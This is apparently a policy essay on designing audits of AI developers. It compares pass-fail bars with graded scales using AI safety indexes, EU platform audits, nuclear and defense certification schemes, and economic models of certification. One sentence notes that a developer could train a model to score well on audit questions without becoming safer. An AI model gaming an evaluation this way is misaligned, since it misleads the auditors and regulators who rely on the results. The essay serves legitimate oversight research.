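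The index also rewards openness directly. Information sharing is one of its six domains and determines a sixth of the overall grade. The domain's indicators include whether the company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. A company with excellent safeguards could still lose marks for disagreeing with the statement. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index avoids this confusion because it is presented as a measure of transparency only.

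The index's current harms domain is a partial remedy, because companies can't earn a good grade there by writing more. Alibaba Cloud has no published safety framework and got an F for risk assessment, but it got a C- for current harms, partly because its models did better on safety benchmarks than reviewers expected. Mistral, which also has no published framework, got an F in both. Someone who reads only the overall grades would miss this difference.

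### Grading a model's answers

AILuminate grades what models do, which avoids the problem of company documents. MLCommons, an industry consortium best known for measuring the speed of AI hardware, released the first version in December 2024. The benchmark sends a chatbot thousands of prompts in twelve hazard categories, including violent crime, self-harm, hate and weapons of mass destruction. Companies can practise on one set of prompts, but MLCommons keeps the set used for official grades secret. Other AI models then judge whether each answer breaks the benchmark's rules.

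The first version had five grades. Four of them compared a chatbot's rate of unacceptable answers with that of a reference system, which MLCommons built from some of the safest small open models of the time:

| Grade | Rate of unacceptable answers |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1% |
| Very good | Less than half the reference rate |
| Good | Between half and one and a half times the reference rate |
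| Fair | Between one and a half and three times the reference rate |
| Poor | More than three times the reference rate |

If the reference system gives unacceptable answers to 2% of prompts, a chatbot with a rate between 1% and 3% is "good". If the reference rate were 10%, a chatbot with a rate of about 14% could still be "good". A relative grade can therefore sound reassuring even when all the systems perform poorly. It can also change when the chatbot hasn't, because a safer reference system would move some chatbots from "good" to "fair".

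The top grade in MLCommons's AILuminate safety benchmark requires that fewer than 0.1% of a model's responses violate the benchmark's standards, so companies can't earn it just by outperforming weak competitors. No model earned it at launch. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models got "very good" and OpenAI's GPT-4o got "good", so a pass-fail test with the same threshold would have failed both, despite their different grades.

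The first version tested single questions and answers. It did not cover long conversations or AI agents that act on a user's behalf, so even an "excellent" grade would have described only part of a model's behaviour.

### KPMG's graduated findings

SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute can grade a company without its permission, but they see little of what happens inside it. An auditor sees far more but usually needs the client's consent to publish what it finds. In the UK, the accounting firm KPMG has tried publishing grades from an audit.

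In 2013 the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates British auditors, introduced longer audit reports that describe the main risks in a company's accounts and what the auditor did about them. KPMG also included its findings in three of these reports, beginning with the one on Rolls-Royce's 2013 accounts. In these "graduated findings", KPMG described management's estimates as cautious, balanced or optimistic, sometimes with a qualifier such as "mildly".

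Suppose a company must estimate its profit on a twenty-year contract to service aircraft engines. Several figures may be defensible under accounting rules. A company that always chooses the highest will look more profitable than a rival that always chooses the lowest, yet both can receive a clean audit opinion. With a graded finding, investors could see which kind of company they were looking at. The US audit regulator declined to require this sort of label in 2017.

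KPMG offered graded findings to all its listed British clients in September 2014, and criticised the traditional report as a "binary yes/no opinion" in standardised text. Collins and Cates (2014), who led KPMG's UK firm and its audit practice, set out the terms in *Sharing audit insights*. They reported that 80% of respondents to a KPMG survey thought audit reports should include findings. The scheme was voluntary because audit findings are confidential. A company had to opt in before the final audit began, so that it couldn't see its grades before deciding.

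That rule was weaker than it looked because companies could guess their findings in advance. Collins and Cates also invited companies to ask what their findings would have been the year before, and KPMG had long reported such findings privately to clients' audit committees. A company whose estimates KPMG had just called optimistic could expect a similar finding and decline.

#### A market for grades

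Collins and Cates were confident that many companies would volunteer. *Assess, Assure and Inform* (Brydon, 2019) lists nine that had done so by August 2019, including the outsourcing company Serco and the insurer Saga. Sir Donald Brydon was leading a government-commissioned review of British auditing after a loss of public trust in the profession.

Brydon could draw on two recent proposals to require graduated findings. The UK government's *Restoring Trust in Audit and Corporate Governance* records that an earlier review, by Sir John Kingman, had recommended that the regulator consider requiring them. In *Independent Review into the Quality and Effectiveness of Audit*, KPMG's submission to Brydon, the firm's chairman, Michael (2019), argued that all large companies should have such findings and that auditors would apply them consistently only if regulators made them mandatory. He also noted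 that no court had yet tested the extent of auditors' liability for them.

Brydon welcomed graduated findings but recommended leaving them to the market. He distinguished them from a graduated opinion, which would grade the accounts as a whole. He found no demand for one among users and kept the overall opinion binary. BDO, another accounting firm, had told him that most users couldn't tell levels of assurance apart and that loan agreements often require an unmodified audit opinion. Others warned that an auditor who could easily give a lesser grade might do so increasingly often to stay on good terms with the client. These objections mostly concern the overall opinion, so they don't rule out grading individual estimates.

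Brydon also rejected the argument that auditors need a common framework before they can grade. He thought auditors who wrote more freely would inform readers better and be less likely to use boilerplate.

Later evidence does not support his optimism about take-up or wording. The FRC's *Snapshot 4: Climate change, COVID-19, alternative performance measures, and graduated findings* reports what academics working for the FRC found in 396 audit reports issued in 2021. Only nine, about 2%, contained graduated findings, and all came from one firm. The findings' wording was "simple and generally formulaic".

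Another 47 reports contained binary findings, which record whether an estimate falls within the range the auditor considers acceptable. In a few of these, the auditor also described an estimate as "acceptable but optimistic", which added a grade to the original two values.

In 2021 the UK government left Brydon's and Kingman's recommendations on audit reports to the regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC). According to IAS Plus' *Enhanced reporting by auditors*, the FRC agreed to consider them together and to consult on any proposals as appropriate.

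The low take-up shows that few companies volunteer to have their auditor grade them in public, even when the auditor is eager, but it doesn't show that investors would ignore the grades. Because so few companies took part, investors could infer little from a refusal, so companies lost almost nothing by refusing. The Illinois law doesn't require a grade, so AI developers would also be free to refuse one. Legislators who want graded findings from auditors with inside access will probably have to require them.

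## The case for a minimum bar with grades around it

A mixed scheme sets a pass-fail bar for a few essential requirements and grades the rest. For an AI developer, the bar might cover testing each new model for biological-weapons abilities before release and protecting model weights against theft. The auditor would grade other areas, such as how thoroughly the company investigates incidents. School inspectors in England similarly give a yes-or-no judgement on child safeguarding and use a five-point scale for most other areas.

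With a minimum bar and grades around it, a company can't make up for a missing weapons test with high marks for staff training, and a company that clears the bar still has a reason to improve. But the scheme needs to set out beforehand which requirements belong in the bar, how the findings combine into an overall opinion, and what each result triggers. Otherwise, the company can lobby for whichever choices suit it once the findings are in.

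The scope of the minimum bar depends mostly on the aggregation rule, which combines individual grades into an overall result. A rule that fails the whole audit for any low grade makes every requirement part of the bar, while one that always passes a good average leaves no bar. Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 falls between the two, because major nonconformities block the certificate but minor ones don't. Audits of large online platforms in the EU provide the fullest public record of how an aggregation rule works in practice.

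### Three opinions under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) puts extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess and reduce the risks their services pose to society, such as the spread of illegal content, and hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act* reports that ChatGPT has until the end of December to meet the extra duties. Under the audit rules, its first audit report would be due about a year after that deadline.

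The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) gives auditors three possible findings for each obligation:

- **Positive:** the platform complied.
- **Positive with comments:** the platform complied, but the auditor has remarks on the benchmarks it used, or recommends improvements that would not change the finding.
- **Negative:** the platform did not comply.

The middle value is a pass, although it sounds like partial compliance. According to the regulation's preamble, the comments "should not concern the assessment of compliance itself". So the scale has two kinds of pass but only one kind of fail. A platform that sent a tenth of its required notices late could get the same negative finding as one that sent none, if the auditor considered a tenth to be material.

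Under the aggregation rule, the overall opinion is positive if every finding is positive, positive with comments if there are comments but no negative findings, and negative if any finding is negative. Every obligation counts equally, so a defect in a complaints form can lead to the same negative opinion as a failure to protect children.

The auditor must recommend improvements, with a timeframe, for every obligation that gets less than a plain positive. The platform then publishes a report on what it will do. It can reject a recommendation if it gives reasons and describes any alternative measures. A negative opinion brings no penalty by itself. The European Commission has to investigate and reach its own decision before it can fine the platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

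### Fewer negative findings, the same overall opinions

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) counts the results of the first two audit cycles. KPMG sells these audits, and its clients have included TikTok and AliExpress, so it has an interest in showing that the audits lead to progress.

| | First cycle (2024) | Second cycle (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Services audited | 19 | 23 |
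| Positive findings | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative findings | 11% | 6% |
| Services with a negative overall opinion | 84% | 83% |

The share of negative findings almost halved, but the share of services with a negative overall opinion barely changed. In the second cycle, 19 of the 21 services that received an overall opinion got a negative one. The exceptions were Stripchat (positive) and Snapchat (positive with comments). Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion. Three reports didn't state an overall opinion, so KPMG inferred one from the findings.

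A simplified sum shows why so many services failed. Imagine a platform with 50 obligations, where each finding has a 94% chance of not being negative and no finding affects another. The chance that it escapes a negative finding on all 50 is:

0.94^50 ≈ 0.045, or about 5%.

At the first cycle's rate of 89% per finding, the chance of a favourable overall opinion is about 0.3%. So an industry could nearly halve its failures on individual findings, and almost every company would still fail overall. To have an even chance of a favourable overall opinion, the platform would need a 98.6% chance of passing each finding.

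Other aggregation rules would treat the same record very differently. The table compares three, using the same invented platform.

| Rule for a favourable overall opinion | 11% of findings negative | 6% of findings negative |
|---|---|---|
| No negative finding on any of the 50 obligations | 0.3% | 5% |
| No more than three negative findings | 19% | 65% |
| No negative finding on ten essential obligations | 31% | 54% |

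The rule that allows three negatives shows the improvement most clearly, but it would pass a platform whose three failures all concerned children's safety. The rule with ten essential obligations prevents that. It doesn't count the other forty, so a regulator would need grades or deadlines to keep pressing platforms to meet them.

Real findings are not independent. In the second cycle, 43% of the findings were negative on the duty to tell people promptly what a platform decided about reported content and how to challenge the decision. By contrast, all the negative findings about companies' compliance departments came from a single platform. When failures cluster like this, more platforms avoid negative findings altogether than would if the findings were independent.

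The fall from 11% to 6% is also less certain than it looks. KPMG's three shares add up to 100%, so they leave out obligations on which auditors reached no conclusion. An obligation that moved from "negative" to "no conclusion" would therefore look like progress. Four of the services were new in the second cycle. Wikipedia's was the only first-cycle report without a negative conclusion, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, but in the second cycle it had the highest share of negative findings. Part of that change may come from KPMG's counting method, because Wikipedia's auditor judged whole articles of the law and KPMG applied each result to every obligation within the article.

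A strict aggregation rule also magnifies differences between auditors, since one negative finding from a demanding auditor decides the overall opinion. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared how auditors of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok had checked compliance with the same duties on algorithms, and found significant inconsistencies in their methods. Two platforms that behaved identically could therefore receive opposite opinions.

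### Benchmarks written by the platforms

Many DSA duties use words such as "timely" or "frequently", which someone has to define before an auditor can find a breach. The delegated regulation requires the platform to give the auditor the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance, and the auditor bases the audit criteria on them. If the platform meets its own benchmark but the auditor has reservations about that benchmark, the regulation prescribes "positive with comments", so the platform still passes.

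Holznagel, in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, gives examples from Facebook's first audit. The DSA requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content. Facebook set the threshold at seven violations in a year, after which it blocked the user's access in the affected country for 24 hours. It defined "timely" handling of complaints as within 72 hours. The auditor, EY, had agreed with Facebook's owner, Meta, not to give opinions on legal interpretation, and Holznagel found no case in which EY had told Meta that a definition was too lenient.

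He argues that auditors who work this way check compliance with the company's reading of the law rather than with the law itself. He thinks companies should supply only the measurements, and auditors should interpret the duties themselves, even if they sometimes disagree with one another, as lower courts do. He concedes that the regulation is ambiguous on this point and that the published benchmarks are useful. Before the audits, outsiders didn't know what Facebook meant by "frequently".

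AI developers in Illinois, who write their own frameworks, will be in the same position as Facebook. Changing the scale or the aggregation rule would not alter that.

### When auditors reach no conclusion

Auditors have repeatedly declined to judge obligations that the European Commission was already investigating. In Facebook's first audit, EY skipped 14 provisions for this reason. EY said the investigation might turn up significant evidence that its auditors hadn't seen, so they couldn't be confident in any conclusion. The European Contact Group, an industry group that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, recommends this approach in many such cases.

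Albert, in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, suspects that auditors also worry they could face legal trouble if they pass a platform and the European Commission then contradicts them. Holznagel finds no basis in the DSA for skipping these obligations and points out that EY reported full cooperation from Facebook. Auditors now give the least scrutiny to the obligations most in doubt, though they can always reach a conclusion on the evidence they have and state that a regulator may know more.

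The regulation requires auditors to explain why they couldn't reach a conclusion, but its aggregation rule doesn't clearly specify how a missing finding affects the overall opinion, and audit firms have handled this differently. In the second cycle, Facebook and Instagram got no overall opinion because of the number of open investigations, while X got a negative opinion in the same position.

BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* covers 75 requirements. BDO gave 51 of them a positive finding, with or without comments. For another 14, the relevant situation had not arisen during the year, so BDO checked only how X had designed its processes. It reached no conclusion on the remaining ten, all of which were under investigation. BDO made no negative findings, but its overall opinion was "Negative" (Qualified). It wrote that without the ten gaps, the opinion would have been positive with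 comments. A reader who compared only the overall opinions would think that X had done worse than Facebook, but the opinions differed because the two accounting firms treated missing evidence differently.

### Google's "partial compliance"

Auditors have also added grades that the regulation doesn't contain. In the 2025 audit of Google Play, EY divided negative findings into three kinds: partial noncompliance that Google had already fixed or dealt with under its improvement plan, partial noncompliance that remained, and outright noncompliance.

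Google (2025) used matching categories in its own statement at the front of the report, but called the first two "partial compliance". The company and its auditor described the same kind of result, and each chose the wording that suited its role. EY's overall opinion was "Qualified (Negative)", but EY wrote that Google Play complied "except for" the problems listed in an appendix, which a hurried reader could take for a pass.

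The extra categories meet a need. A breach that a company fixed after two months differs from one that is still going on, and the regulation itself calls for auditors to record breaches that lasted for a limited period. But the categories are unofficial, so other firms don't have to use them, and KPMG had to merge them all into "negative" to compare the reports. If the regulation defined two or three grades of failure, readers could compare failures across platforms, and companies would have less room to rename them.

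### X's two auditors and its fine

X's first auditor, the consultancy FTI, ignored the industry group's advice and judged obligations that were under investigation. It was the only auditor in the first cycle to give negative findings on the duties to assess and reduce risks to society. FTI reported, for example, that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system and advertising affected those risks. X said it had assessed risks related to its use of data but didn't produce the assessment.

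X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, saying the European Commission might interpret the duties differently. It then replaced FTI with BDO, which followed the group's advice and reached no conclusion on them. The DSA lets companies change auditors, and some other EU rules require them to. But only two of the 19 original services changed auditors, and Albert considers X's choice conspicuous because X could expect BDO to withhold a conclusion on these duties.

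On 5 December 2025, within days of the second-cycle reports, the European Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA. It found that the blue checkmarks X sold to users were deceptive, that its public database of advertisements was inadequate, and that it had obstructed researchers' access to data. BDO had reached no conclusion on any of these subjects. Its overall opinion was also negative, but this agreement is little evidence of the audit's accuracy, because BDO based the opinion on gaps in its assessment and not on anything it had found wrong.

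The case continued after X was fined. The European Commission accepted X's proposed remedies in July 2026 (Boursorama, *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025*, 2026). X is still trying to have the decision that imposed the fine annulled in court, with the support of the US government (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026).

FTI's negative findings on risk concerned different duties, and later events have made those duties more important. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, argues that the duties should have helped prevent the sexualised images that people made with X's Grok chatbot in late 2025 and early 2026. BDO's audit covered the period to June 2025, so it could not have caught the images, but BDO could have examined whether X had fixed the weaknesses in its risk assessments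 that FTI had reported a year earlier.

Meta's case is similar. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, the European Commission alleges that Meta failed to properly assess and reduce the risk of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. It says the risk stayed largely unchanged through four annual risk assessments. Meta can still contest the allegation. Its auditors had reached no conclusion on those duties in the first audit cycle, and open investigations again prevented many conclusions in the second.

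Even a clear negative finding may change little. According to Scott and Jahangir (2026) in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, FTI has twice rated Pornhub noncompliant on protecting minors, and Pornhub has again refused to verify the age of all its users. Pornhub argues that age checks would push people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. The DSA fixes in advance how findings combine, but a repeated negative finding has no automatic consequence.

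### A conditional pass with a deadline

The US Defense Department fixes both in its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which it has been adding to contracts in phases since November 2025. Contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information generally need Level 2, which has 110 security requirements. Depending on the contract, the company assesses itself or hires an accredited assessor. Each requirement that applies is either met or not met.

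The score starts at 110, and the contractor loses five, three or one points for most unmet requirements, depending on their importance. A contractor that meets every requirement gets final status. A contractor with gaps can get conditional status, but only under three conditions:

- It scores at least 88, which is 80% of the maximum.
- Every unmet requirement is worth one point. The main exception covers encryption that is in use but lacks the required government validation.
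- No unmet requirement is on a short list that contractors can't defer, which includes a written security plan and control of physical access.

The contractor then has 180 days to close the gaps and pass a follow-up assessment. If it misses the deadline, the conditional status expires and it can't win new contracts that require Level 2. Level 1 has only 15 basic requirements, and contractors can't defer any of them.

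A hypothetical contractor that meets every requirement except limiting access to its systems to authorised users loses five points, scores 105 and gets no status. Another, with 22 deferrable gaps worth one point each, scores 88 and gets conditional status. A scheme based on the score alone would rank the first contractor far higher, even though an outsider might be able to get into its systems.

The rule could still misjudge the second company. Twenty-two small weaknesses may together give an attacker an easy way in, and a simple sum of points ignores how they combine. The weights also reflect the department's judgement of importance, not a measured effect on break-ins. But contractors know the rule and its weights before the assessment, so they can't argue afterwards that a missing security plan was a minor matter. A regulator also can't quietly let a temporary exception run for years.

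CMMC is too new to show how many contractors close their gaps on time. Contractors have a strong reason to meet its deadline because the Defense Department is their customer and can withhold contracts. An AI auditor has no contract to withhold, so a law or a large buyer would have to impose the consequence for missing a deadline.

### Colours that set the regulator's response

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) grades failures instead of passes. Under the oversight scheme it introduced in 2000, inspectors assign each significant problem at a nuclear power plant a colour according to its effect on safety. Where they can, they use a model of the plant to estimate how much the problem raised the annual chance of damage to the reactor core:

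| Colour | Added annual chance of core damage |
|---|---|
| Green | Less than 1 in 1,000,000 |
| White | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Red | More than 1 in 10,000 |

The colours provide a common scale for findings that are hard to compare, such as a pump that failed a test and a guard who slept on duty. Inspectors follow decision charts for security and emergency planning, where estimates of core damage don't help. The company also reports performance indicators, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns, and these indicators get colours under the same system.

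The NRC uses a published table, the action matrix, to decide how to respond to the colours. If everything is green, the plant gets only routine inspections, although the company still has to correct any violations. One or two whites lead to an extra inspection of the causes. A yellow, or three whites in the same area of safety, leads to a broader one. A red or several yellows lead to a wide-ranging inspection of the whole plant and possibly formal orders. In the last column, the NRC doesn't allow the plant to operate. The minimum bar is therefore at the far end of the scale, and the company faces several smaller consequences before reaching it.

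This design reduces the problem of verdicts that are too drastic to issue, because a white finding costs the company some money and embarrasses it but doesn't cut off anyone's electricity. Companies still have a reason to dispute whether a finding is green or white, because a white finding brings extra inspections. In 2006 the US Government Accountability Office reported that 97% of more than 4,000 inspection findings had been green. That figure alone isn't enough to tell whether the plants were very safe or the inspectors were lenient.

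The scheme also missed a serious problem at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002, workers there discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The plant's ratings had been green. The NRC gave the problem a red finding only after the damage had built up for years, because a graded response works only on problems that someone has found.

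AI regulators have no counterpart to a reactor model with which to estimate how much a gap in a filter adds to the chance of a catastrophe. They could still use decision charts like those for security. An auditor who finds a broken safeguard could ask whether the AI model had passed a capability threshold, how long the safeguard was down, and whether anyone exploited the gap. The auditor could then use the answers to assign a colour without estimating the probability of a catastrophe.

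### Choosing the bar for AI developers

A requirement belongs in the minimum bar if good work elsewhere can't make up for failing it, and if competent auditors would usually agree on whether a developer meets it. In AI, these two conditions often conflict. An auditor can easily confirm that a developer tested a model for biological-weapons abilities before release. It matters more whether the test was good enough to reveal those abilities, but that is much harder to judge.

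If the bar covers only what is easy to check, companies can clear it with paperwork. Albert reports that most auditors in the first DSA cycle assessed risk duties by checking that platforms had documented a process and linked each risk to some countermeasure. A scheme could avoid this by setting a minimum grade for a few critical subjects. For example, a developer might need at least three out of five for the quality of its weapons tests, however well it did on everything else. Auditors would still disagree about grades near the minimum, but on three or four subjects instead of fifty.

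The scheme would also need a rule for missing evidence. Brundage and colleagues recommend adverse inferences, which would cover evidence the developer withheld without good reason. If evidence was missing for a reason outside the developer's control, the auditor could leave the overall opinion open and publish what they found. This would have avoided the contrast between X and Facebook.

CMMC's 180-day deadline may be too long for AI, since a developer could replace the model before then. A condition that bars the developer from launching another model until it closes the gap would make that harder. It would also place the greatest burden on the companies that release most often.

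Someone other than the developer has to set the minimum bar, or the developer will define it the way Facebook defined "frequently". In Illinois, a published list of breaches that always count as material would serve as the bar, and auditors could grade the remaining commitments in the detailed part of the report.

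## Whether a bar or a scale makes developers do more

Neither a bar nor a scale always makes developers do more, as an example with three hypothetical AI developers shows. Their safeguards score 30, 55 and 85 out of 100. Raising a score by *x* points costs a developer *x*²/100 million dollars, so 10 points cost $1 million and 20 points cost $4 million. A developer raises its score only when the extra sales are worth more than the cost.

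Suppose a pass-fail audit sets the bar at 70 and a pass is worth $10 million in sales. The developer at 55 spends $2.25 million to gain the 15 points it needs and passes with 70. The developer at 30 would have to spend $16 million to gain 40 points, so it stays at 30. The developer at 85 already passes, so it has no reason to improve and stays at 85.

If the same $10 million is spread over a scale with grade boundaries at 40, 60, 80 and 100, each boundary is worth $2.5 million. The developer at 30 pays $1 million to reach 40 and stops, because going on to 60 would cost another $8 million. The developer at 55 climbs to 60 and stops. The developer at 85 pays $2.25 million to reach 100.

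The scale produces a higher average score, 66.7 against 61.7, but the bar gets two developers to 70 and the scale only one. Which result matters depends on how the harm occurs. A hospital that uses one company's diagnostic system depends mainly on that company's safeguards, so if a score of 70 is adequate, the bar protects more hospitals.

An attacker who wants help with a biological weapon can pick whichever model has the weakest safeguards. The bar at 70 does nothing to prevent that kind of harm, because the weakest developer stays at 30. The scale raises that developer to 40, which helps only if safeguards at 40 stop attackers who could get past safeguards at 30.

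A law could deal with the weakest developer by keeping anyone who fails off the market, which would also make a pass more valuable. If a pass were worth $17 million, the developer at 30 would pay the $16 million to pass, and all three would end at 70 or above. Spreading the $17 million over the four grade boundaries would still leave the developers at 40, 60 and 100.

### Moving the bar

The bar at 70 is slightly too far for the weakest developer to climb. A developer will climb *x* points for a reward of *v* million dollars if *x*²/100 is less than *v*, or equivalently if *x* is less than 10√*v*. That is about 31.6 points for a $10 million pass and about 15.8 for a $2.5 million grade. Dividing the reward by four halves how far a developer will climb to the next boundary, but it also puts some boundary within reach of more developers.

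| Rule | Starts at 30 | Starts at 55 | Starts at 85 | Average | Number at 70 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward | 30 | 55 | 85 | 56.7 | 1 |
| Bar at 50 | 50 | 55 | 85 | 63.3 | 1 |
| Bar at 60 | 60 | 60 | 85 | 68.3 | 1 |
| Bar at 70 | 30 | 70 | 85 | 61.7 | 2 |
| Bar at 85 | 30 | 85 | 85 | 66.7 | 2 |
| Bar at 90 | 30 | 55 | 90 | 58.3 | 1 |
| Grades at 40, 60, 80 and 100 | 40 | 60 | 100 | 66.7 | 1 |
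| Grades at 25, 50, 75 and 100 | 30 | 55 | 100 | 61.7 | 1 |
| Exact score, $0.1 million a point | 35 | 60 | 90 | 61.7 | 1 |

A bar at 60 makes developers do more on average than either scale does, and it also makes the weakest developer do more. A bar at 90 makes them do less on average than either scale, because only the best developer tries to reach it. How well a scale works also depends on where its boundaries fall. With boundaries at 25, 50, 75 and 100, two of the three developers find that the next grade is not worth the effort.

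An exact score is the most predictable rule. Every developer gains five points, wherever it starts, because a sixth point would cost $0.11 million and earn only $0.10 million. But a regulator that knew roughly where developers stood could get more improvement from them with a well-chosen pass mark.

The example assumes that auditors measure quality accurately and that buyers or regulators reward each result as described. It also leaves out cheating. A developer that can train its model to do well on the audit's questions, without making it safer, can collect the reward under any of these rules.

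### Why an exact score can draw less effort

Pradeep Dubey and John Geanakoplos (2010) studied students who care about how they rank against their classmates. They showed that letter grades can get the most effort from students of unequal ability by making them compete for a limited number of good grades, as Harbaugh and Rasmusen explain in *Coarse Grades* (2018).

Suppose one developer scores 85 without effort and another scores 55, and effort adds ten points to either score. If the auditor publishes exact scores, the stronger developer ranks first without trying and the weaker one can't catch up, so neither has a reason to work. If the auditor publishes only letter grades, with an A starting at 90, the stronger developer has to work to get the A that separates it from its rival. This argument holds only if developers care about rank and the auditor sets the boundary just above what the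 leader scores without effort.

### Why certifiers report less than they know

Many certifiers measure quality finely but publish only a pass, possibly because doing so is more profitable. In a 1999 model by the economist Alessandro Lizzeri, sellers know the quality of their own products, buyers don't, and a single certifier chooses both its fee and how much to reveal. According to Harbaugh and Rasmusen, the certifier earns the most by passing everyone except the very worst.

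To see why, suppose that developers' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and buyers pay $1 million for each point they expect. The certifier earns the most by passing almost everyone, although buyers then learn almost nothing from a pass. They expect a certified developer to score 50 and an uncertified one about zero, so the certifier can charge nearly $50 million, and even a developer with a score of 5 will pay. If the certifier published exact scores instead, its most profitable fee would be $25 million, and only developers above 50 would pay it.

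Competition can change this, because competing certifiers in Lizzeri's model can end up disclosing quality in full (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2013, *Fear of Rejection?*). A law can also specify what the auditor must report, as EU law does for online platforms. The model is most relevant to voluntary AI certificates, where an assessor might design the scheme, set the fee and face few rivals.

A certifier with no interest in profit may still have a good reason to hold back detail. Harbaugh and Rasmusen assume that the certifier wants only to inform the public, that applying is voluntary, and that it takes every applicant the same time and trouble. A mediocre company won't go to that trouble for a certificate that shows it is mediocre, but it might for a pass that it shares with better companies.

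Their simplest case again spreads quality evenly, here from 0 to 100. Suppose that applying costs as much as 40 points of reputation are worth. The table compares three ways to report the results. The typical error is the square root of the average squared gap between a company's true quality and the public's estimate. It would be 29 points without certification.

| What the certifier publishes | Who applies | Typical error in the public's estimate |
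|---|---|---|
| Exact scores | Companies at 80 or above | 21 points |
| A pass from 50 | Companies at 50 or above | 14 points |
| A pass from 40, exact scores from 80 | Companies at 40 or above | 10 points |

With exact scores, the public learns everything about the top fifth of companies and very little about the rest. Harbaugh and Rasmusen prove that, under their assumptions, exact scores for everyone are never the most informative choice. The best scheme is always either pass-fail or "honors" grading, which gives middling companies a plain pass and the best companies exact scores. When applying costs very little, the best scheme gives only a small group a plain pass and is close to exact grading.

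They also find that several letter grades can be useful when the public already expects more of some companies than of others, because one pass mark can't suit them all. A little-known AI developer might undergo an audit to earn a B, while a famous one would do so only for an A.

The argument depends on companies being free to stay away. Harbaugh and Rasmusen checked it against a database of environmental labels from rich countries. Only five of the 174 voluntary labels gave exact grades or more than a few levels, while all five mandatory labels did. This pattern fits the argument, though five mandatory labels is a small sample. The British companies that declined KPMG's graduated findings also fit it.

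Illinois and the EU make audits compulsory, so they don't need to offer vague results to attract companies. For a voluntary certificate such as ISO/IEC 42001, a finer public grade could lead weaker companies to drop out. But these results concern only what the public learns. The model holds quality fixed, so it can't show which scheme makes companies improve.

### Hidden rejections

Farhi and colleagues study sellers who can try a demanding certifier, fail in private, and then go to an easier one. In their basic model, sellers don't know whether their product is high or low quality. The demanding certifier approves only high-quality products, while the easier one approves both kinds. A seller can go straight to the easier certifier, or try the demanding one first and lose time if the product is rejected.

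Each seller's choice affects the others. Suppose that half of all products are of high quality. If every seller goes straight to the easier certifier, a product with its certificate has a 50% chance of being good. If half the sellers try the demanding certifier first and nobody learns of their rejections, the chance falls to one in three:

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.50) = 1/3.

Here 0.25 is the share of good products that went straight to the easier certifier, and 0.50 is the share of poor ones, which all end up there. If every seller tries the demanding certifier first, the easier certificate proves that the product is poor. As the easier certificate loses value, more sellers have a reason to try the demanding certifier first.

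No individual seller wants the public to hear about a rejection, so certifiers that want customers keep rejections quiet. Farhi and colleagues attribute this secrecy to sellers choosing their certifier, not to sellers paying for certification. Having the government collect the fee would therefore not end the secrecy if developers could still choose their certifier.

In the model, forcing certifiers to publish rejections can leave buyers less informed, because some sellers stop trying for the demanding certificate and buyers then can't tell good products from poor ones. An AI developer that had to disclose every failed audit might likewise avoid strict auditors. A law that prescribes one minimum audit for everyone would prevent that.

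### Refrigerators at the Energy Star line

Appliances offer better evidence on how companies respond, because researchers could observe what happened when a government agency moved the bar. Energy Star is a voluntary US label for products that use less energy than the legal limit allows. In *Bunching with the Stars*, Houde (2022) compiled data on the electricity use of refrigerator models on sale in the United States from 2003.

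Until January 2004, a full-size refrigerator earned the Energy Star label if it used at least 10% less electricity than the legal limit. The Environmental Protection Agency raised the requirement to 15% that month and to 20% in April 2008. In each period, manufacturers mainly offered refrigerators that just met either the legal limit or the Energy Star requirement, and few that used even less electricity.

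The agency usually announced a stricter requirement a year before it took effect. Manufacturers introduced models that met it during that year and dropped the old ones soon after. The clusters moved with the requirement, so a natural stopping point in refrigerator design is unlikely to explain them. The speed of the change also suggests that manufacturers could have made more efficient models earlier if they had seen a reason to.

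Each company tended to sell both certified and uncertified refrigerators, so the clusters did not separate responsible manufacturers from careless ones. Buyers paid about 1% to 6% more for certified refrigerators. AI developers also sell several models, and if only one is audited, the others could stay just above the legal minimum.

Houde considers two explanations for the lack of refrigerators well above the bar. Many buyers may look only for the label, in which case manufacturers gain nothing from extra efficiency. Manufacturers may also hold back improvements to avoid prompting a stricter requirement. In *The Incidence of Coarse Certification*, he warns that a simple certificate can "crowd out high quality" in this way.

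Publishing detailed measurements beside a pass-fail verdict won't necessarily reward a developer for going beyond the bar. Refrigerators in US shops already had to carry a separate label with their estimated energy cost, yet manufacturers still clustered their models at the Energy Star threshold. Houde (2018), in *How consumers respond to product certification and the value of energy information*, found that the Energy Star label helped some buyers pay attention to energy but led others to ignore the more accurate figures. Professional buyers of AI systems may read an audit more carefully than shoppers read a refrigerator label.

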